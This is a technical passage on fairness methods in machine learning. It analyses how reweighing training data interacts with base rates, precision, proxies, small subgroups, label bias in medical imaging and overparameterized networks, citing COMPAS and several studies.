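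A second conflict involves precision, the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct, which is also called positive predictive value or PPV. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that precision, the two error rates and the base rate constrain one another. In a group of $n$ people, a model with false negative rate FNR correctly flags $np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the $n(1-p)$ people without the outcome gives

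$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier is perfect.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, the score labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right in both groups. Both statements were correct. The recorded reoffending rates in the Florida data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, or odds of 1.04 and 0.64. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false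 positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

The relation lets a developer choose which quantity differs. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that precision and false negative rates can both be equal across groups if false positive rates are allowed to differ. Chouldechova calculated that to keep precision and false positive rates equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision and use a different cut-off for each group. She also notes that Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar conflict for scores. When base rates differ, a score that means the same probability in every group can't also match across groups in both its average for true cases and its average for everyone else.

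A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the trade-off between similar precision and similar error rates. Two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both. With a common threshold of 50%, precision is similar (73% and 69%), but the first group has a higher false positive rate (27% against 9%) and the second has a higher false negative rate (53% against 28%). Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% brings both of its error rates to 27%, almost level with the first group's. Its precision then drops to about 54%, calculated from Chouldechova's relation.

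Those two thresholds equal the two base rates, so FairBalance's weights would produce the same rule. Reweighing separates the thresholds by the same distance in log-odds, but their position depends on the group sizes. If the groups were equally large, the thresholds would be 60% and 39%. If the first group made up nearly all the data, they would approach 50% and 30%, and almost all of the change would affect the second group.

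Lower precision can harm the people a fairness method is meant to help. Yang, Chang and Chen prove that when an attribute-aware classifier is optimal under a parity or error-rate constraint, the constraint never raises precision in the group that gains positive predictions and never lowers it in the group that loses them. In lending, the extra approvals go to applicants who are less likely to repay than those the bank already accepted. Some will default, which will damage their credit records and make the group look riskier in the next round of data.

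### Levelling down and the case for parity

Philosophers including Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp have discussed the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that it is hard to say what anyone gains when a policy closes a gap only by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) raise this objection against much of fair machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. For instance, equalizing the rate at which a cancer screening model catches tumours often makes it miss more tumours in the group it had served best, so more patients in that group go untreated even though the fairness metric improves.

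Part of this objection applies to reweighing. In the simulations with a higher-rate minority, three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more of the minority's cases. But the model also found about as many extra cases in the majority, so other patients benefited. The objection is stronger against methods that help nobody. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on photographs of celebrities with a penalty for unequal true positive rates. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell in every group, including the one that started with the lowest accuracy. They recommend reporting the worst-off group's accuracy, which would reveal such a failure. It would not reveal the minority's additional missed cases in the simulations, because the minority had the lower false negative rate both before and after reweighing.

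If positive predictions are not scarce, a developer can avoid lowering either group's scores. In the 30%/10% example, the weights separate the groups' thresholds by 1.35 in log-odds. Leaving the 30% group's threshold at 50% and lowering the 10% group's to 21% creates the same separation without taking a positive prediction from anyone, but it produces more positives and more false alarms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that a fairness rule should demand equality only where no group ends up worse off than it would be without the rule. Reweighing would fail this condition whenever base rates differ and a positive prediction is a benefit, because it always shifts the two groups' scores in opposite directions.

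Goethals and colleagues agree that levelling down, or harming one group merely to create equality, is wrong, but argue that the objection changes when resources are limited. If a clinic has 100 follow-up appointments, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another, and leaving some unused would itself be levelling down. They prove that, with a fixed number of positive decisions, minimizing the worst-off group's harm means giving every group the same harm. The proof assumes that a group's harm falls steadily as it receives more positive decisions, as the false negative rate does.

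Reweighing comes close to this fixed-supply case. It preserves the overall rate of positive labels in the training data, and in the simulations with a higher-rate minority, the model flagged a little over 9% of people both before and after reweighing. If a clinic can see only that many patients, the transfer from the minority to the majority is hard to avoid when the goal is equal miss rates. But reweighing keeps the number flagged near that level even when the clinic could see more patients and nobody chose that limit.

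The argument so far applies only when a group with more true cases should receive more positive predictions. In other cases, parity may be the right goal even though it raises measured error. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) builds on a distinction by Friedler and colleagues between two worldviews. According to "What You See Is What You Get", the recorded data reflect people's real abilities, so recorded differences between groups are real. According to "We're All Equal", the groups do not really differ, and any recorded difference comes from the measurement.

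Hertweck and colleagues distinguish two versions of the second view. In the first, groups are equal in what they can do today, so the records are wrong. In the second, groups had equal potential at birth, but unequal schools, incomes and connections gave them different abilities. The records are then accurate, and an employer who enforces parity is compensating for an earlier disadvantage. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the justice of the cause doesn't by itself settle whether parity is right, and they give two counterexamples to the rule that parity is right exactly when the difference has an unjust cause.

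*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) accepts parity if unjust circumstances caused the difference between groups and if enforcing parity at least does not harm the group that is already disadvantaged. Parity fails the second condition in a screening programme where the minority has the higher base rate, because reweighing takes diagnoses away from that minority. It may meet both conditions in hiring where the minority has the lower base rate. Chouldechova similarly considers parity well suited to employment and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending. The same weights can therefore be defensible in hiring and harmful in medicine, even when group shares and base rates are identical.

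### Small cells and effective sample size

The results so far apply on average or with unlimited data, but in a real dataset, large weights may rest on very few people. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 2% of whom have the positive label, while the overall rate is 20%. The group's 20 positives each receive a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and its 980 negatives each receive a weight of 0.80/0.98 = 0.82. In training, the 20 positives count as 200 people, but they still provide only as much information about the group's positive cases as 20 people can. If half of them have some symptom, the standard error of that share is 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 real people.

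Survey statisticians have a measure for this loss, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted records is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. *balance* (2023), a paper on a survey-weighting software package, describes it as the approximate number of independent observations that would give an estimate with the same variance. *FOSSIL* (2025) applies the idea to model training, relating a trained model's error on new data to $n_{\text{eff}}$ instead of $n$.

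For the group of 1,000, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 20 × 100 + 980 × 0.67, or about 2,653. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,653 = 377, so the group has lost over 60% of its information by this measure. In general, reweighing leaves a group with base rate $p$ the following fraction of its original size, where $P$ is the overall base rate:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{P^2}{p} + \dfrac{(1-P)^2}{1-p}}$$

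The loss depends only on the group's base rate $p$ and the overall rate $P$. It grows as $p moves away from $P$, and grows quickly when one label is rare in the group. In the example with two equal-sized groups, the group with a 30% base rate keeps 95% of its effective sample size and the group with a 10% base rate keeps 90%. Group share matters indirectly, since a small group can be further from the overall rate and has fewer people to lose.

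The effective sample size for the whole dataset can hide the problem. If the 1,000 people belong to a dataset of 10,000 and the other 9,000 have a base rate of 22%, the overall rate is 20% and the effective sample size is about 8,570, a seemingly modest loss of 14%. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) also calculates the measure within each group when comparing treated and untreated people. Fairness reweighting needs the same precaution.

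Kish's formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, and reweighing derives its weights from the outcome. The group's weighted base rate has no noise, since it is exactly 20% whichever 20 members are positive. The noise comes from the features. If three of the 20 positives share an unusual feature by chance, they count as 30 cases in training, and a flexible model may fit the coincidence as if it were a general pattern.

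Davoudi and colleagues may have encountered this kind of instability when they weighted surgical patients by language. The false positive rate among non-English speakers fell from 0.84 to 0.29 times the rate among English speakers, although the small test sets could also explain a change that large.

Dividing people by several attributes at once makes the groups smaller, and small groups can have extreme base rates by chance. Suppose a group of ten people is drawn from a population whose true rate is 20%, the same as everyone else's, so it needs no correction. The group still has a 38% chance of containing at most one positive. If it has one, reweighing doubles that person's weight. If it has none, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can make up for the missing examples.

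Groups in real data can be very small. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) divides patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, by ethnicity, gender and insurance, and evaluates predictions of death for each combination. The 30 resulting groups contain between 9 and 817 patients, with medians of about 45 patients and five deaths. The model predicted between one-third and all of the deaths, depending on the group. Some of that variation is noise, but groups with at least 100 patients also differ, and checking one attribute at a time would miss those differences.

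Ordinary confidence intervals can make such results look more certain than they are. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the usual variance formula multiplies an estimated proportion by one minus itself, so the variance approaches zero when the estimate is near 0% or 100%. If a model catches all five deaths in a group, the formula gives an interval with no width, while an exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%. A before-and-after comparison in that group can show a large gain or loss from reweighing that would disappear with the next five patients.

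Fairness metrics that combine many small groups have the same problem. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) tests such metrics on 18 datasets and describes two ways they fail as groups shrink. Metrics that combine the groups' estimated rates without accounting for uncertainty become meaningless. Others can still be estimated, but only by lowering the standard of fairness, which leaves the smallest groups with the weakest protection.

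## When other features reveal the protected attribute

The shifts calculated so far apply to a model that receives the protected attribute. An attribute-blind model must give the same score to everyone with the same features, so the effect of the weights depends on which groups share each set of features.

### The log-odds shift in an attribute-blind model

Take all the people who share the features $x$. Weighting multiplies the number of positives among them by those positives' average weight, and the number of negatives by the negatives' average weight. A model that learns the true probabilities in the weighted data therefore shifts its log-odds at $x$ by

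$$\log\frac{E[w(S,1)\mid x,\,Y=1]}{E[w(S,0)\mid x,\,Y=0]}$$

where $S$ is the group and $E$ denotes an average over the people at $x$ with the given label. This follows directly from the definition of the weights and includes the attribute-aware formula as a special case. If the features reveal the group completely, everyone at $x$ belongs to one group $s$, and the shift is $\log\,[w(s,1)/w(s,0)]$, as before.

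At the other extreme, the features carry no information about the group among people with the same label. The positives at $x$ then have the same mix of groups as the positives in the whole dataset, and their average weight is

$$\sum_s P(s\mid Y=1)\,w(s,1) = \sum_s P(s) = 1$$

The same holds for the negatives, so the shift is zero and reweighing does nothing. Such a model already satisfies equalized odds, because its features have the same distribution in both groups among actual positives and among actual negatives. If base rates differ, a useful model will still have a parity gap, which the weights can't change. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) warns more generally that after pre-processing, even if the label is independent of the group in the training data, the features may not be, so a classifier's output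 can still differ between groups.

Most datasets fall between these extremes. Suppose the two groups are the same size and have base rates of 30% and 10%. The model's only feature is a proxy that matches a person's group with a fixed probability, whatever their label. For this kind of proxy, the sAUC equals that probability.

| Probability that the proxy matches the group | Log-odds shift if the proxy indicates the 30% group | Log-odds shift if it indicates the 10% group | Difference between the groups' average shifts | Gap in average scores before reweighing (percentage points) |
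|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.23 | +0.27 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | +0.61 | 0.84 | 12.8 |
| 1 | −0.54 | +0.81 | 1.35 | 20 |

The difference between the groups' average shifts falls quickly as the proxy weakens, because scores shift less and more of them shift in the wrong direction. At a match probability of 0.9, the difference is 62% of the attribute-aware value, and at 0.7 it is 15%. With a 90% match, 100 of the 1,000 people in the 10% group have the other group's proxy value, and reweighing lowers their scores from 28% to 20%. It also raises the scores of 100 people in the 30% group from 12% to 20%. If a positive prediction is a benefit, the method disadvantages a tenth of the group it is supposed to help, although the lower scores are more accurate because these people's true probability is 10%.

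In every row, reweighing brings everyone's score to 20% and closes the gap completely. The shift at 0.7 is small because a model with a weak proxy has less of a gap to close. The proxy predicts the label only through its correlation with the group, so it stops being predictive once the weights remove the link between group and label. For a pure proxy like this one, reweighing has the same effect as deleting the feature. This remains true if the model has other features, provided they are unrelated to both group and proxy among people with the same label. Reweighing then restores equalized odds but leaves the parity gap that comes from the other features.

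The district in the loan example was a pure proxy too. Reweighing would raise the repayment score of everyone in the district from 51% to 56% and lower everyone else's from 58% to 56%. This would benefit the 160 members of group A who live in the district and disadvantage the 60 members of group B who live elsewhere.

In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, group membership affected the outcome but was unrelated to the other features. Suppose they had left the group out of the model's inputs in the condition where a 20% minority had the higher base rate. By the formula, reweighing would have changed log-odds by no more than about 0.02 in either direction, compared with −0.26 for the minority in the attribute-aware model. The shift isn't exactly zero because the features and label together still carry a little information about the group. But leaving out the group would itself have lowered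 the minority's log-odds by 0.5 to 0.6, about twice as much as reweighing did in the attribute-aware model, because the model could no longer account for the minority's higher base rate.

### How an irrelevant feature becomes useful

Reweighing removes the influence of a pure proxy, but it can increase the influence of an irrelevant feature. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use the protected attribute during training but not for prediction. Reweighing an attribute-blind model is one such method. In the paper's main example, a simulated employer had chosen among 2,000 job applicants purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. The researchers trained a classifier with a constraint that limits the correlation between its output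 and the protected attribute. The classifier nearly equalized the hiring rates, but partly by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers, while some long-haired men with less experience gained one.

They didn't test reweighing on these data, but a simpler example shows that reweighing can have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied for a job. The employer hired 40% of the experienced applicants of each sex and nobody else. Three-quarters of the men and a quarter of the women had experience, so the base rates are again 30% for men and 10% for women. Nine in ten women and one in ten men had long hair, regardless of experience.

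| | Women | Men | Score without weights | Score with reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, long hair | 225 | 75 | 40% | 54% |
| Experienced, short hair | 25 | 675 | 40% | 30% |
| Not experienced | 750 | 250 | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary model would ignore hair length, which doesn't predict hiring among people with the same experience. Reweighing makes it predictive, because experienced applicants with long hair are mostly women, whose positive labels now count double. The predicted chance of being hired drops from 40% to 30% for an experienced woman with short hair and rises to 54% for an experienced man with long hair.

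Hair length and the district have different effects because the base-rate gaps have different causes. In the loan example, group A repays more often than group B even among people with the same features, and the district is a rough proxy for the group. In the hiring example, experience explains the whole gap in hiring rates between men and women. The weights remove that gap anyway. To reproduce the equal rates, an attribute-blind model then has to use something like hair length to tell men from women.

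Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data to which they had added bias. They used about 9,000 applications to a computer science master's programme at a large American university, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates. To simulate discrimination, they relabelled 25% of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The correlation constraint changed the model's decision from admission to rejection for 43 test applicants, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Five people are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the harm doesn't require an artificial feature like hair length.

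The constraint could close only part of the gap because the method behind it relies on an approximation. The model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate without the constraint and at most 77.6% with it. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly 100% when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that no classifier is more accurate than one with group-specific thresholds on the true probabilities, among classifiers that select the same share of each group.

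If the features reveal the group completely, a sufficiently flexible attribute-blind model can reproduce any rule that uses the group. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that takes the attribute as an input. They also point out that these methods give developers an incentive to add features that predict only the protected attribute, because better proxies improve the trade-off between accuracy and parity.

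### When both groups gain or both lose

Suppose the employer in the hiring example interviews everyone who scores at least 35%. Without weights, all the experienced applicants get interviews, 750 men and 250 women. With reweighing, only those with long hair do, 75 men and 225 women. The weights were supposed to help women, but fewer women get an interview, and the gap between the sexes reverses. The example is extreme because all the experienced applicants start with the same score. Reweighing could not reduce the number of women interviewed in an attribute-aware model, where it always moves the two groups' scores in opposite directions.

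In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang and colleagues show that attribute-blind fairness has this possibility built in. When both kinds of error cost the same, the most accurate attribute-blind classifier whose parity gap between groups $a$ and $b$ stays within a given tolerance gives a positive prediction if the probability of a positive label exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}\left(\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)} - \frac{P(b\mid x)}{P(b)}\right)$$

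The number $t$ depends on how large a gap is acceptable. The bracket compares each group's share among people with features $x$ with its share of the population. When those shares match, the bracket is zero and the threshold stays at one half. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes at once. The correction is then a weighted sum of the probabilities that a person belongs to each group.

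Reweighing also depends on the mix of groups at $x$, but it doesn't generally produce this threshold. It could do so only if the positive and negative weights had the same sum in every group. In the 30%/10% example, they add up to 1.81 in the 30% group and 2.89 in the 10% group. A reweighed attribute-blind model therefore tends to lose more accuracy than necessary for the parity it achieves.

Yang and colleagues call people "advantaged-like" if the correction raises their threshold and "disadvantaged-like" if it lowers it. Both categories can include members of both groups. People whose features resemble the other group's are called "masked" candidates. As the fairness requirement tightens, the classifier first changes decisions for people who are close to the threshold and whose features strongly indicate one group. If these people are all advantaged-like and had positive predictions, they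 lose them. The advantaged group loses more, so the gap narrows, but masked members of the disadvantaged group also lose positive predictions. Both groups gain positive predictions if the people affected are all disadvantaged-like and had negative ones.

It may be most common for some people in each group to gain a positive prediction while others lose one. In that case, a stricter fairness requirement can first lower the disadvantaged group's positive rate and later raise it above where it started. Precision can also rise or fall in either group. Yang and colleagues prove that these outcomes are possible and identify sufficient conditions for them, but their theory does not show how often real datasets meet those conditions. A developer can check a particular dataset by counting how many people in each group gain and lose a positive prediction. The parity gap alone would not distinguish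 a gain for one group from a loss for both.

### Subgroup separability and biased labels

Medical imaging offers a way to study these effects, because a neural network usually receives only the image but may be able to infer the patient's sex, age or race from it. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from a basic rule of probability:

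$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

A network's prediction for an image averages the predictions that would be right for each group, weighted by the probability that the patient belongs to that group. If the image reveals the group, the network can learn a separate relationship between image and diagnosis for each group; otherwise, it applies the same averaged relationship to all of them.

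One way to measure separability is to train a network to predict the group. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the AUC of these networks ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. Race was also highly predictable from chest X-rays, with AUCs of 0.936 and 0.951 in two datasets. For skin images, the AUC was 0.723 for sex, 0.803 for age and 0.891 for skin type.

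Jones and colleagues tested the effect of separability by simulating underdiagnosis. They relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. In the five combinations where separability was below an AUC of 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. The networks could not treat the mislabelled group differently, so the correct labels of other patients largely offset the errors. At higher separability, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

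All six combinations with separability above 0.9 come from two collections of chest X-rays, and all five below it use images of skin or retinas. Because the two groups differ in more than separability, these results don't establish 0.9 as a threshold. The retinal dataset was also the smallest in the study, which makes a real drop in accuracy harder to detect there.

Group fairness metrics may also fail to detect label bias when separability is low, as Jones and colleagues warn. If enough labels are wrong in one group's records, a network that can't tell the groups apart will miss more cases in every group. A comparison between groups would then find no disparity, even though only one group's records were mislabelled.

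A network that can infer the group doesn't necessarily use that ability. Jones and colleagues froze their trained diagnostic networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the group. In networks trained on the biased labels, group prediction improved as the groups became easier to separate in the images. They found no significant relationship in networks trained on the original labels. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) explain this with a condition for unbiased data, which is that features revealing the group should not help predict the label once the visible signs of disease are taken into account. When the condition holds, relying on those features would not improve a well-trained network's predictions. Differences between groups in labelling or prevalence can violate the condition.

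In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) varied separability, or how easily a network could tell groups apart, within one collection of 192,090 mammograms. Their network classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. In one set of experiments, they grouped images by the maker of the X-ray machine, which a network could identify perfectly. In another, they assigned images at random to three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart. They then relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense, in one group at a time. The table gives the share of truly dense images in the mislabelled group that the network classified as dense. The researchers set the decision threshold on separate validation images, using either correct labels or labels with the same bias.

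| Mislabelled group | Share of the images | No mislabelling | Biased training, correct validation labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

When the mislabelled group was small and separable, the damage stayed largely within it. Correct validation labels helped little because the network had learned to give lower scores to that manufacturer's dense images, while the threshold depended mostly on the Hologic majority. Mislabelling Hologic images lowered scores throughout the dataset. A threshold based on correct labels compensated for this, but one based on biased labels made it much worse, because mislabelled dense images counted as false alarms and pushed the threshold up. With biased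 validation labels, the rate fell to about 0.83 in all three random groups, including the two with correct labels.

The comparison does not completely separate the effect of group size from that of separability, because each random group held a third of the images and no manufacturer did. Another limit is that machine manufacturers are easier to distinguish than many groups of people. But because the comparison uses one task and one kind of image, it is better evidence for the role of separability than a comparison of X-rays with skin photographs.

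Reweighing has to act through the same term, $P(a\mid x)$. If underdiagnosis lowers a group's recorded base rate, reweighing will give that group's positive labels more weight. An attribute-blind network can apply this correction specifically to the group if other features reveal who belongs to it, which is also when the harm from the bias is most concentrated. If the features don't reveal membership, any change in the scores affects all groups alike.

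Separability may also change during training. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that biased labels made groups easier to distinguish in the internal features of networks that outline objects in images. Separability measured on those features can therefore partly reflect the labels. To learn how much the images themselves reveal, a developer needs a separate classifier trained to predict the group, like the one Jones and colleagues used.

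### Dropping the attribute or its strongest proxy

The simplest way to handle an unwanted attribute is to delete it. In the 30%/10% example, deleting it cuts the gap in average scores from 20 percentage points to 3.2 if the remaining proxy matches the group 70% of the time, but only to 12.8 if the proxy matches 90% of the time.

Deleting the strongest proxy as well helps only if the remaining features can't replace it. Suppose the model has two proxies that each match the group 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. The gap in average scores is then 15.6 points, and deleting one proxy reduces it only to 12.8.

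In each of two datasets, Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature that correlated most strongly with the protected attribute, then trained logistic regressions on ten random splits. On Adult, a set of American census records from 1994, the model predicted high income and the protected attribute was marital status. Removing the feature greatly reduced both the parity gap and the gap in true positive rates. On Folktables, a newer collection of census data, the model predicted employment and the protected attribute was race, and removing the feature had almost no effect.

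The result fits the calculation, because the other features identify marital status in Adult almost perfectly but reveal race in Folktables only weakly. But the datasets also differ in other ways. Before any removal, the gap in true positive rates was 0.36 on Adult and only 0.05 on Folktables, so there was little to improve on Folktables. The gap in base rates was 38 percentage points on Adult and 6 on Folktables. Two datasets aren't enough to tell which of these factors mattered most.

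A second experiment isolates the effect of proxies better because it varies them within each dataset. Ceccon and colleagues changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative and removed features one at a time, starting with the strongest proxy, until the rest could no longer predict the attribute. With all features present, changing every positive label among women in Adult, where the attribute was now sex, raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.08 to 0.55. The equivalent change on Folktables raised it only from 0.05 to 0.09, partly because the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell. Removing the proxies reduced the gap caused by the same amount of mislabelling on both datasets, and more so on Adult.

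Removing a proxy can also make predictions less accurate, which these gaps do not measure, because some proxies, like income in the loan example, also predict the outcome. In the hiring example, experience is the most predictive feature and also differs sharply between men and women. Deleting hair length would not change the ordinary model, which does not use it, but it would stop a reweighed model from using hair length to identify women.

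Deleting proxies therefore affects how well reweighing works. Reweighing influences an attribute-blind model only through the information the features carry about the group, and each deleted proxy removes some of that information. If a developer removes all of it, so that the features have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, the average weights return to 1 and reweighing has no effect.

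## When features predict the outcome well or the model fits its training data exactly

Even an attribute-aware model, which doesn't need proxies to respond to the weights, can keep a large parity gap after reweighing. Reweighing equalizes the rate of positive labels in the weighted training data, but the new people the model scores are unweighted. If a feature predicts the label well, the model will still make more positive predictions in the group with more positive labels. Kamiran and Calders tested their method under these conditions, weighting only the training data.

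### A model with one binary test

For the two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 30% and 10%, an attribute-aware model might have only one other input, a test that is right 85% of the time for positives and negatives alike. In the 30% group, the test comes back positive for 255 of the 300 people with a positive label and 105 of the other 700, so a positive test means a 71% chance of a positive label. In the 10% group, it comes back positive for 85 of the 100 people with a positive label and 135 of the other 900, so the chance is 39%. At a threshold of 0.5, the unweighted model gives a positive prediction to 36% of the first group and nobody in the second.

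Reweighing gives both groups a base rate of 20%, so a positive test produces a score of 59% in either group. The 220 people who tested positive in the group with an original base rate of 10% now cross the threshold, and the parity gap falls from 36 points to 14.

The same predictions show no gap when they are counted with the training weights. Each group has 200 weighted positives and 800 weighted negatives, and the test flags 170 of the positives and 120 of the negatives, for a total of 290, or 29%. A developer who measured parity on the weighted data would conclude that the method had worked completely.

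If the test is instead right 95% of the time, a positive result gives a score of 89% in the 30% group and 68% in the 10% group before reweighing, and 83% in both groups afterwards. Every score changes, but none crosses the threshold, so no decision changes and the gap in selection rates stays at 18 points.

If a test is right with probability $q$ and the base rate is $p$, a positive result lifts the score above 50% when $pq > (1-p)(1-q)$, or $q > 1-p$. Without weights, the test must be right more than 70% of the time to produce positive predictions in the group with a 30% base rate, and more than 90% of the time in the group with a 10% base rate. With reweighing, it must be right more than 80% of the time in both groups.

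| How often the test is right | Positive predictions without weights (30% group, 10% group) | Positive predictions with reweighing | Parity gap without weights (points) | Parity gap with reweighing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 0 |
| 85% | 36%, 0% | 36%, 22% | 36 | 14 |
| 95% | 32%, 14% | 32%, 14% | 18 | 18 |
| 100% | 30%, 10% | 30%, 10% | 20 | 20 |

Only the weakest test leads to full parity, and only because the reweighed model then predicts no positives for anyone. Group share also matters. If the group with the 30% base rate made up a fifth of the data, the overall base rate would be 14%, and a test would have to be right more than 86% of the time for the model to predict any positives. The model using the test that is right 85% of the time would then predict none either.

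In the last three rows, the reweighed model has the same error rates in both groups. By the earlier formula for equal error rates, the remaining gap grows as the test improves. Removing it also becomes more expensive. Kamiran and Calders calculated the cost for a model that can only change predictions at random within each group and must keep the total number of positives. Each point of parity then costs

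$$2\,(2\,\text{acc}-1)\,P(a)\,P(b)$$

points of accuracy, where acc is the model's accuracy and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the group shares. Closing the remaining gap would cost about 5 points with the test that is right 85% of the time and about 8 with the one that is right 95% of the time. A model with finer scores can do better by changing its least certain predictions first. Finer scores also leave some people near the threshold for the weights to move, as in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where reweighing halved the gap even though the features predicted well.

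### When weights stop affecting the boundary

In the example, many people share the same test result and group but have different labels, so any model must get some of them wrong, and the weights influence which ones. A model with enough parameters and detailed enough features may be able to reproduce every label in the training data. If it does, its parity gap on that data equals the raw difference in base rates, whatever the weights.

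Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weights affect such models. They trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relationship. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure comes from majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, but the comparison still suggests that the weights had little effect. Flipping 5% of the training labels made no difference, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too.

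The reason lies in the loss that these networks minimize. Once a model classifies an example correctly with log-odds of size $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

so a weight of 2 has the same effect as subtracting 0.69 from the example's log-odds. That matters when the log-odds are around 1. But the loss never quite reaches zero, and a model that has fitted everything can keep reducing it by making all its log-odds larger. When they reach 20 or 30, a difference of 0.69 hardly affects where the boundary lies. Reweighing's weights in the 30%/10% example run only from 0.67 to 2, far milder than those Byrd and Lipton tried.

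Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) show formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate, weighted and unweighted training approach the same boundary, the one with the widest margin between the two classes. The positions of the training examples determine this boundary, regardless of their weights.

Weights that change during training don't avoid the problem. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for a broad class of methods that includes worst-group training. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the examples' feature vectors, so training can only reach parameters that differ from their starting values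 by such a sum. If no example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others, exactly one reachable set of parameters fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore produce that set. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, unweighted training, fixed weights and worst-group weights all arrived at the same parameters.

The result extends to very wide neural networks, where the gap between the weighted and unweighted models shrinks as the networks get wider. The proofs assume long training, and very wide networks behave more simply than most networks in use. The condition on the features fails whenever two people have identical features but different labels. This is common in tables with a few coarse columns, such as age band, sex and education, so weights can still affect even a very flexible model trained on them.

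### What happens to small groups in large models

If the weights fade, a flexible model often does badly on some groups, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In one task, they trained networks to classify hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much more common among women. They weighted the four combinations of hair colour and sex equally and measured the error rate on whichever combination had the most errors. This worst-case error rate was 25.6% for the smallest network and rose above 60% as the researchers widened the network, even though average error fell. The large networks classified every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, the smallest combination, but did badly on new photographs of blond men.

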